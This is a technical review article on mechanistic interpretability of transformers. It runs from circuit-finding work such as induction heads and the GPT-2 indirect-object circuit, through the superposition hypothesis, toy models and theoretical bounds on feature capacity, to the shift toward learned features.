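# Superposition and the shift from circuits to features in transformer interpretability

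## Circuit finding in transformers and where it got stuck

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal steps by which a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training sets the network's weights automatically, without recording what any of them is for, so researchers have to work backwards, like a programmer who has a compiled program but no source code. From 2020 to about 2023, much of this work consisted of finding circuits, which are small sets of connected parts of a network that together carry out some behaviour. Many researchers have since switched to first extracting "features", which are properties of the input or steps of a computation that the network is thought to represent, and then looking for circuits among those. The argument for this change rests largely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.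 Other researchers think that single neurons or pieces of the weights are better units, and the question was still open at the end of 2026.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get a higher probability of coming next.

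In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described transformers in a way that later circuit work adopted. Their description centres on the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. Because layers only add, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written. Researchers can therefore multiply the matrix one layer uses to write to the stream by the matrix a later layer uses to read from it. The product is a "virtual weight", an effective connection between the two layers, however many others lie between them.

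A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between token positions. Its attention heads run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to write back to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a 768-dimensional residual stream, 12 attention layers with 12 heads each, and 12 MLP layers with 3,072 neurons each.

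The values at one place in the network define a point in a vector space, the activation space of that place. A direction in this space is a particular mixture of the values. In the residual stream, no direction is special before one looks at the data. If someone rotated every vector in the stream and rotated the reading and writing matrices to match, the model's outputs would stay the same (setting aside the normalisation steps between layers). There is therefore no reason to expect in advance that the stream's 400th coordinate is more meaningful than any other direction.

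Neurons are different because of the nonlinear function. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns two hidden units with values (3, −1) into (3, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 90 degrees to (1, 3), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (3, −1). The results differ because ReLU acts along the neurons' own axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. A privileged basis gives some reason to expect that training will line up meaningful properties with single neurons, but it does not guarantee this.

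### Three claims and a research programme

The circuit programme began with image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that researchers study individual neurons and weights as biologists study cells, and made three claims, which it called speculative. The first was that "features are the fundamental unit of neural networks" and correspond to directions in activation space, often to single neurons. The second was that "features are connected by weights, forming circuits", which researchers can study rigorously. The third was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

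Their best-documented example was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron responded to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation, and together the neurons covered all orientations. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence. Images optimised to excite a neuron showed curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. When they rotated a photograph, one detector stopped responding as its neighbour became active. The weights provided stronger evidence. The positive weights between an early curve detector and a later one of the same orientation lay along a curve, while early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibited the later one. The group then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and the artificial version behaved much like the original.

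The programme is most persuasive here because a claim about a small circuit implies what will change when someone edits a weight, so it can be proved wrong. The third claim had much less evidence behind it. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image models, and called this evidence anecdotal.

### Attention heads and induction

Image classifiers of that period had no attention heads, so the approach needed new tools for language models. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had no MLP layers at all and at most two attention layers. They showed that the work of a head splits into two parts. Write $x_i$ for the stream vector at position $i$. Leaving out a scaling constant, the head gives each pair of positions a score

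$$s_{ij} = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$$

and turns the scores for position $i$ into weights $A_{ij}$ that are positive and sum to one. It then adds to position $i$ the vector

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V x_j.$$

The product $W_Q^T W_K$, called the query-key or QK circuit, determines which earlier positions the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$, called the output-value or OV circuit, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Holding the attention weights fixed makes the logits of an attention-only model a linear function of the tokens.

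In a model with one attention layer, the split into QK and OV circuits let Elhage and colleagues read rules directly from the weights. Each rule links an earlier token, the current token and a possible next one, as in "keep … in mind". The split also explained a class of errors. The QK circuit links "keep" to "in", while the OV circuit separately links "keep" to "mind", so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay". The researchers found many such errors in their models. They were cautious about how much they understood, because one expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, and they compared their understanding to knowing how to query a large database.

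With two layers, heads can build on each other, and the most important product of this was the induction head. Take the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where the model splits the surname into "Durs" and "ley". The right continuation is "ley", and the model can find it in two steps:

1. In the first layer, a "previous token head" at the position of "ley" attends one place back and writes into the stream that the token before this one was "Durs".
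2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "Durs" compares its own token with those records. The position of "ley" matches, the head attends there, and its OV circuit raises the logit of "ley".

A single layer cannot do this, because the position of "ley" holds no information about the preceding token when the head computes its scores. The circuit predicts [B] after [A][B] … [A], whatever A and B are. To test this, Elhage and colleagues ran their model on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads attended where the theory predicted. They later found that a software bug had affected one diagram. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to several recent tokens, so the circuit was somewhat more complex than they had first reported.

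In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) suggested that induction heads, in a looser form that also matches similar tokens, account for most in-context learning in large models, meaning a model's ability to predict late tokens in a text better than early ones. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's last occurrence and raises that token's logit. They studied 34 transformers, using snapshots from training and more than 50,000 removals of single heads, and found that induction heads and most in-context learning appeared together in a short phase early in training. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement in in-context learning shifted with them.

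This evidence was causal for small attention-only models but, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, correlational for large models with MLP layers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided causal evidence in models with MLP layers, though for one artificial task. Removing all induction heads from models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced prediction of synthetic token sequences to chance. A model of 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but lost most of its accuracy, while removing equally many random heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues proved for a minimal task and a modified transformer that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. They observed that three of those dimensions accounted for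 the emergence of the induction head.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Induction heads are a mechanism that many behaviours might use. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, instead set out to explain one complete behaviour of a real language model. In their task, indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by an average of 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time.

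The researchers mainly used path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They then repeated the first run but substituted values from the second along one chosen route, such as from a particular head directly to the logits. If the logit difference fell sharply, that route had carried information the task needs. They worked backwards from the output, finding the heads that affected the logits directly, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on.

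The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The table describes their roles in the example sentence.

| Class of head | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went", just after the first "John" | Brings in information about the token "John" |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and records where it stands |
| Induction | second "John" | Attends to the token after the first "John"; its output also marks the name as repeated |
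| S-inhibition | final token | Attends to the second "John" and reduces the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | final token | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | final token | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | final token | Copies the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5 per cent, because eight backup heads compensated. They guessed that the backup heads had developed because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. This is a problem for the whole method, because removing a part to learn what it does can change what the other parts do.

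Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria. To run it alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the sentences with unrelated names. The criteria were:

- **Faithfulness**: the circuit alone should do the task about as well as the model. It reached 87 per cent of the full logit difference.
- **Completeness**: if one removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model, the two should still behave alike. This held when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. A search for the worst case found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.
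- **Minimality**: every head should matter. Each one shifted the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, given a suitable choice of other heads to remove.

Faithfulness was the easiest of the three criteria to satisfy. A cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit, but failed the completeness tests badly. Even the full circuit's 26 heads are an incomplete account, as the failed worst-case search shows. The circuit still suggested a weakness in the model. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, the group added a sentence that repeated the other name as well, and GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because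 they can compare new findings with a known circuit.

All this took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, which starts from a graph of all the connections between the chosen parts and works from the output back to the input. At each connection it substitutes the value from a prompt that lacks the behaviour, and if the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold, it deletes the connection. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should exceed 17, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But it tended to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers, and its results changed with the threshold, the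 measure of success and the choice of substitute prompts. Conmy and colleagues also pointed out that the human-made circuits they scored it against were probably imperfect. ACDC outputs only a list of connections, so a person still has to work out what each part does.

### Where it got stuck

The largest gap in these results is the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their 2021 framework and called this a major weakness. They analyze attention by multiplying weight matrices together, which is impossible across an MLP layer's nonlinear function. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers in their main experiments either. In a side experiment, they could remove any single MLP layer after the first without much harm, but removing all of them left GPT-2 small unable to do the task. So the IOI circuit depends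 on MLP computation that it does not describe. The attention-only method fails even on a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand" in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

The obvious next step was to study MLP neurons the way Olah and colleagues had studied curve detectors, by establishing what each neuron responds to and then reading the weights between them. That plan needs neurons with a describable meaning, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* had already reported a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it contained whiskers and shiny car fronts, but no shared shape that might explain both. Some researchers who favour neurons as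 units have since interpreted this evidence differently. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The observation is older than the circuit programme. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* traces it to Szegedy and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. It also cites 2020 work by Geva and colleagues, in which neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Such counts depend on what the observer treats as one pattern. For example, Olah and colleagues did not count a neuron that responds to dogs' heads facing either left or right as polysemantic, because both cases are dogs' heads.

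Neurons with several meanings make circuits even harder to interpret than individual neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them separately. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" such neurons into pure ones after training or to train networks that did not have them. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) made progress on the second plan by replacing the nonlinear function in the MLP layers with a different one. In blinded tests, people found a substantially larger share of the neurons interpretable, with little or no loss in performance.

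Bricken and colleagues took this approach further and concluded that it could not fully succeed. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. A simple example shows why. Suppose four situations are equally common, each with its own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the model can predict that case perfectly but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours a neuron that responds to two situations. This toy case is very restricted, but it agrees with what the group saw in its trained models. Polysemantic neurons can therefore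 have causes other than superposition, which was the cause most researchers in this line of work had in mind.

Attention heads, the part of the transformer that had yielded the most findings, had a related problem. A head's name describes where it attends or what happens when someone removes it, which may not be the information it passes on. The S-inhibition heads carried two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position had the larger effect. The induction heads in the same circuit are a clearer case, because an induction head by definition copies a token. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position information in the output of the induction and duplicate token heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names and kept the positions, the effect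 was under 8 per cent of that drop. On this task, the induction heads served as pointers to a place in the sentence, which their known behaviour on repeated text did not suggest. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads did this. In 2026, Sawant and Krejčí's review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still warned that attention patterns in general indicate where information may flow but not what it is.

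Wang and colleagues could separate the two signals because they guessed that the signals might exist and built sentences to pull them apart. For most heads in most models, nobody has such a guess. *Zoom In* had used features as the nodes of a circuit, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a circuit of whole heads was coarser. A finer circuit would require a list of the directions that carry meaning in the residual stream and the MLP layers. The architecture singles out no directions in the residual stream. In the MLP layers it singles out the neurons, but many of them have several meanings.

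## How a network could hold more features than dimensions

Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. There are then too few neurons for each feature to have its own, which would explain why so many neurons respond to several features. Researchers had speculated about this for some years before Elhage and colleagues produced what they believed was the first clear demonstration, in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks on synthetic data, so they knew every feature in advance and could see how the trained networks represented each one.

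### Directions, sparsity and overlap

The hypothesis rests on two assumptions. One is that features are directions. Suppose a layer has $m$ dimensions and represents $n$ features. Each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, which is a vector of $m$ numbers, and a value $x_i$, which is zero when the feature is absent from the input. The layer's activation vector is the sum

$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots + x_n W_n,$$

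or $h = Wx$ for short. The values can depend on the text in any complicated way, and only the step from values to activations has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues had a practical reason to expect this. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of activations, so it can pick up a feature stored as a direction in a single step, while other ways of storing it would take several layers to decode. They also pointed to word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". There are exceptions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, cite quantities that language models represent along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions.

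The other assumption is that features are sparse, meaning that nearly all the $x_i$ are zero on any one input. Most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, and most patches of a photograph do not contain a dog's head.

Neither assumption defines a feature. Elhage and colleagues' working definition was a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular. This definition fits their account of superposition, in which a small network noisily simulates a much larger one that has a neuron for every feature.

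A space of $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ directions at right angles to each other. If the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $m$. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) constructs about a million vectors of length one in 1,024 dimensions, and no two of them have a dot product larger than about 0.06 in absolute value (0 would be a right angle and 1 the same direction).

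The price of the extra directions is interference. To read feature $i$, one can take the dot product of the activations with its direction:

$$W_i \cdot h = \lVert W_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j.$$

The sum on the right is what leaks in from the other features. If they are sparse, few of its terms differ from zero.

Superposition is a claim about the directions of features, polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and either can occur without the other. If two features each have their own neuron and their directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, both neurons will respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, though, and rotating them back recovers the original arrangement. Shi and colleagues therefore use the term superposition only when the directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature accurately. They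 also describe 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which some neurons became polysemantic even though the networks had enough neurons for every feature. This happened because the random starting weights happened to favour the same neuron for several features and training kept them there. Conversely, the residual stream has no neurons, but it could still hold more features than dimensions.

### The toy model

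The main model in *Toy Models of Superposition* squeezes $n$ feature values into $m$ dimensions and tries to restore them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

The same directions serve for writing and reading, and $b$ holds one adjustable number, a bias, for each feature. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

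$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ reflects the fact that some features matter more than others for a real task.

Without the ReLU there is no superposition. A purely linear model stores the $m$ most important features at right angles and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. Its loss has two competing parts, roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

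Without a ReLU, representing another feature reduces the error from features left out, but once the dimensions have run out, it increases the error from interference by at least as much. Feature values are never negative, so when interference pushes the output for an absent feature below zero, the ReLU resets it to zero, which is the correct value. If only one feature is active, negative interference therefore adds no error. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too, by pushing the output below zero.

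The model gains more from superposition when features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues gave it five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

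An opposed pair is the easiest case to calculate, and Shi and colleagues do so for two features that are either 0 or 1. Both share one dimension, with $h = x_1 - x_2$. The decoder reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This is exactly right unless both are active, when they cancel and the decoder reads both as absent. If each is active independently with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature and always reading the other as zero costs $p$. For features active 1 per cent of the time, that is 0.0002 against 0.01, a fiftyfold difference, and sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. (If the model instead guesses the dropped feature's average, the threshold is one third.)

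The decoder has to be nonlinear, because a linear one can account for at most half of each feature's variance here, no matter how rare the features become. So a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations) could score poorly on a feature that the network can decode well.

### The pentagon

The pentagon works in a similar way, but an active feature also produces positive readings for its neighbours. Take five vectors of length one, 72 degrees apart, and number them around the circle. Neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and non-neighbours have a dot product of cos 144° = −0.809. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for its two neighbours and −0.809 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.309 on every feature reduces the neighbours' readings to 0. The table gives the final readings for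 one active feature and for neighbouring and non-neighbouring pairs.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even when only one feature is active, the bias also lowers that feature's reading to 0.691. Trained models compensate with longer vectors. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of −0.447, a single active feature with value 1 gives a reading of exactly 1 and its neighbours still read zero, but a value of 0.5 gives a reading of only 0.28.

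The bottom row shows the serious failure, in which the model loses both features that are present and outputs one that is absent. Features 1 and 3 each reduce the other's reading by 0.809, to 0.191, and the bias takes that below zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.309 from each, and the bias reduces its total from 0.618 to 0.309.

Whether this arrangement reduces error depends on how often two or more features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues examined pentagons at a feature density $p$ of 5 per cent. If the features are independent, about 20 per cent of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 2.3 per cent have two or more. For features that are either 0 or 1, the average squared error with the unit vectors above is about 0.044 per input, compared with about 0.14 if two features get their own dimensions and the network guesses the average for the other three.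 At a density of 50 per cent, 81 per cent of inputs have two or more active features, and the pentagon's error is about 1.47, compared with 0.75 for the alternative. As features become rarer, the error from dropping one falls in proportion to $p$, while the error from features being active together falls in proportion to $p^2$.

### Sharp transitions

The change from one arrangement to another is abrupt. Elhage and colleagues isolated this change by training models with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. There are three sensible solutions: drop the second feature, drop the first, or store them in opposite directions. Each solution has its own loss curve, and where the curves for the two best solutions cross, the best weights jump from one configuration to another, as in a phase change such as melting.

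They also trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. A feature with no overlaps has $D_i = 1$, and each member of an opposed pair has ½. One might expect the fractions to slide down smoothly with rising sparsity. In fact they clustered at particular values that correspond to regular shapes: ¾ for tetrahedra, ⅔ for triangles, ½ for opposed pairs, ⅖ for pentagons. Features in different shapes were at right angles and did not interfere.

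When features differ, the shapes distort gradually before switching to a different arrangement. If one feature in a pentagon becomes rarer, the others move towards it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model drops it and the remaining four form two opposed pairs. Correlation also affects the arrangement. The models tended to use right angles for features that occur together and opposite directions for features that never do, since those cannot interfere with each other.

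Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was peculiar to their model, and there is evidence for this. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues, which uses a quadratic activation function, favours one large block of overlapping features over small polygons. The dependence on sparsity is better supported than the pentagons, because it follows from how rarely sparse features are active at the same time.

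### Computing with shared neurons

Besides storing features, each layer of a network has to compute new ones from those it receives. The stronger form of the superposition hypothesis is that a layer can do this while the features remain in superposition.

To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input. The task requires a nonlinear hidden layer, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature. The network had 40 hidden neurons and 100 inputs, which now ranged from −1 to 1 when active. When the inputs were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. As the inputs became sparser, some neurons came to represent several features of low importance, and when each input was active only once in a thousand examples, all the neurons were highly polysemantic.

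In a similar model, they worked out how some of the shared neurons operate. One neuron might have input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, with output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If B is −1, the neuron's activation is ½. It correctly adds 1 to the output for B and adds only ¼ to the output for A. If A is 1, the activation is 2, and the neuron correctly adds 1 to the output for A but wrongly adds 4 to the output for B. A second neuron corrects this error by responding to A and inhibiting the output for B strongly enough to make the total negative, which the ReLU at the output then sets to zero.

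This shows that neurons with several meanings can carry out a computation, but the task is very simple. *Compressed Computation* (2025) also objects that the hidden layer in such models is smaller than the input, which makes it hard to distinguish computation in superposition from a network merely forcing a computation through a narrow layer.

Shi and colleagues review later experiments in which a low loss was misleading. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the architecture had mixed a small linear combination of the other features into each target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

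Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the clean task. Under squared error, it again handled half the features and dropped the rest. Under fourth-power error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it learned to share neurons between features. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. When they transplanted one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the second feature became the strongest output in every pair they tried. Training can therefore find this kind of solution, but whether it does depends on a seemingly minor choice of loss, and language models are trained with neither of these two losses.

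Mathematical constructions show what is possible for a network with suitable weights, whether or not training would find them. The standard task is to compute the logical AND of many pairs of features, each either on or off. Shi and colleagues summarise a solution by Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. It has three parts:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs with weight 1, and give it a bias of −1. The neuron is then active only if at least two of its inputs are.
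2. To read the AND of inputs A and B, average the neurons that are connected to both. If A and B are both on, all of these neurons are active.
3. Rely on sparsity for the rest. Other active inputs can also set off some of these neurons, but if few inputs are on, this affects only a small share of the average.

Each AND is spread over many neurons, and no neuron is dedicated to a single AND. For a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed error, the required number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs, the base-2 logarithm to the eighth power is already about 25 billion, so the theorem describes growth but does not give a usable estimate for a real layer. If the inputs are already in superposition, the required number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of the number of inputs.

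Hänni and colleagues also proved that suitable random networks make all the pairwise ANDs readable to some accuracy without any training. So even if a researcher can read "A and B" from a layer, the layer may contain that information by accident, and later layers may not use it.

### How many features fit

The limits on storage are very different from the limits on computation. For storage, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes storing features linearly, as a sum of directions, from reading them linearly, with one fixed weighted sum for each feature. Elhage and colleagues had treated these properties as going together, but a layer may have the first without the second, as in the toy example with two features in one dimension.

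Garg and colleagues allow at most $k$ features to be active at once, with values between −1 and 1, and require each feature's value to be read to within a fixed error on every such input. If any reading method is allowed, classical results on recovering sparse signals show that about $k \log(n/k)$ dimensions are enough for $n$ features. For linear reading, they prove that about $k^2 \log n$ dimensions are enough and that nearly as many are necessary. In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but with linear reading, doubling the number of features active at once roughly quadruples the width required.

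The square comes from how leaks add up. If $k$ features are active and the total error must stay below $\epsilon$, it is enough for each to leak at most $\epsilon/k$. With about $(\log n)/\mu^2$ dimensions, $n$ random directions overlap by less than $\mu$, and setting $\mu = \epsilon/k$ gives $k^2 (\log n)/\epsilon^2$. The harder half of the proof shows that no other arrangement needs far fewer dimensions. For on-off features, adding a bias to each reading and applying a rising activation function such as ReLU doesn't help much either.

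These guarantees cover the worst case. A pentagon doesn't meet them for $k = 2$, since some pairs always collide, but it does well on average when two features are rarely active together. The proofs also require the direction that reads a feature to be nearly at right angles to the directions that store the others. The storing directions themselves can be nearly parallel to one another, contrary to a common picture of superposition.

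Computing with features takes many more neurons than representing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, consider a fixed architecture whose parameters can be set to compute any list of $n$ pairwise ANDs in any order. Their lower bound comes from counting the $n!$ possible orders of a list. The parameters must distinguish between these orders, so they must contain at least $\log_2(n!)$ bits, or about $n \log n$. A layer with $m$ neurons in and out has $m^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, $m$ must be at least about $\sqrt{n \log n}$. Equivalently, $m$ neurons can compute at most about $m^2/\log m$ features. The argument still holds if the network makes mistakes on some inputs.

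They also construct networks that come close to this limit. For inputs that take part in few ANDs, they give each output its own random set of neurons and send both of the relevant inputs there, whereas Hänni and colleagues give each input its own random set. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found the same mechanism in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

| Task | Main conditions | Width, up to constant factors |
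|---|---|---|
| Store $n$ features, read by any method | At most $k$ active | $k \log(n/k)$ is enough |
| Store $n$ features, read linearly (Garg and colleagues) | At most $k$ active; fixed error on every input | $k^2 \log n$ is enough; $(k^2/\log k)\log(n/k)$ is necessary |
| Compute all pairwise ANDs of $n$ superposed inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | Fixed number active; fixed error | $\sqrt{n}$, times logarithmic factors, is enough |
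| Compute any ordered list of $n$ ANDs (Adler and Shavit) | At most two inputs active; fixed depth and precision | $\sqrt{n}\log n$ is enough; $\sqrt{n \log n}$ is necessary |

The last two rows are consistent because they describe different problems. Hänni and colleagues compute all of the roughly $n^2/2$ pairs of $n$ inputs with fewer neurons than the lower bound would allow for that many outputs, but their network performs one fixed task, while the bound is for an architecture that can perform any task in a large family. A trained language model also computes one particular function, so the bound applies to it only by analogy. Adler and Shavit's construction is limited because the size of the network it requires grows exponentially with the number of features active at once.

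Even so, the gap between the rows affects how many features one should expect to find. A layer might store an enormous number of features, but the next layer can take only as many weighted sums as it has neurons. Garg and colleagues conclude that later layers must do more than pick out features one at a time. If the limit on computation is even roughly right for real networks, a model computes with far fewer features than it could store, though possibly still many more than it has neurons.

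### Why features would have to come first

If the hypothesis is true of a language model, which is a separate empirical question, researchers must know the direction that stores one feature and the direction that reads another to calculate the connection between them. They multiply the weight matrices by these two directions, which gives the virtual weight of the previous section, applied to features instead of whole layers. On this view, researchers could read the curve-detector circuit straight from the weights because its neurons happened to match features. Elhage and colleagues concluded that circuit analysis would not work in general until someone had solved superposition, by which they meant finding a way to list all of a model's features. They also wanted such a list for safety, since it might let someone show that a model contains no circuit for a harmful behaviour such as deliberate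 deception.

One way around the problem would be to study narrow tasks. The toy models often kept co-occurring features at right angles to each other, so the features active on one kind of text might barely interfere, even if many features overlap across the whole model. This could partly explain why task-specific circuit studies worked as well as they did. Elhage and colleagues considered this approach inadequate for safety, where an explanation has to hold for all inputs, including unusual ones.

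*Toy Models of Superposition* considers three ways to obtain a full list of a model's features. Two are plans that Olah and colleagues had already proposed for polysemantic neurons, preventing superposition during training and untangling it afterwards, and the third combines them. Prevention is easy in the toy models, where a penalty on the hidden activations removes superposition, but it raises the loss, and a large model's performance might suffer severely. Untangling means searching a trained model's activations for the feature directions, a problem known in statistics as sparse coding. This does no harm to the model, but there might be a thousand or more times as many directions to find as neurons, and nobody knows the right number in advance.

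Such a search also assumes that there is one correct list to find. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which there is. It treats activations as a fixed matrix times a list of non-negative feature values, at most $K$ of which are above zero. Suppose the data are rich enough to explore every combination of features. Then any other dictionary that has as few entries as possible, and uses as few as possible per input, needs at least $2K$ entries to describe some input. The true dictionary is therefore the only one of this kind that always uses fewer than $2K$. The condition on the data is demanding because many features in real text rarely or never occur together. Without it, two different dictionaries might describe the same activations equally well.

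## The case for learned features as the units of computation

If superposition spreads a model's features across its neurons, studying a single neuron means studying a mixture of features. Many researchers concluded that features are the right units to study, and that they could extract them from a trained model well enough to work with. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that features are the basic units of computation in models, much as cells are the building blocks of living things. They cautioned against taking the comparison too literally, because their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy" and changes as the tools improve. To study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, they used 30 million learned features. A learned feature is a unit of a dictionary that researchers train on a model's activations, and it may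 not match a feature that the model uses.

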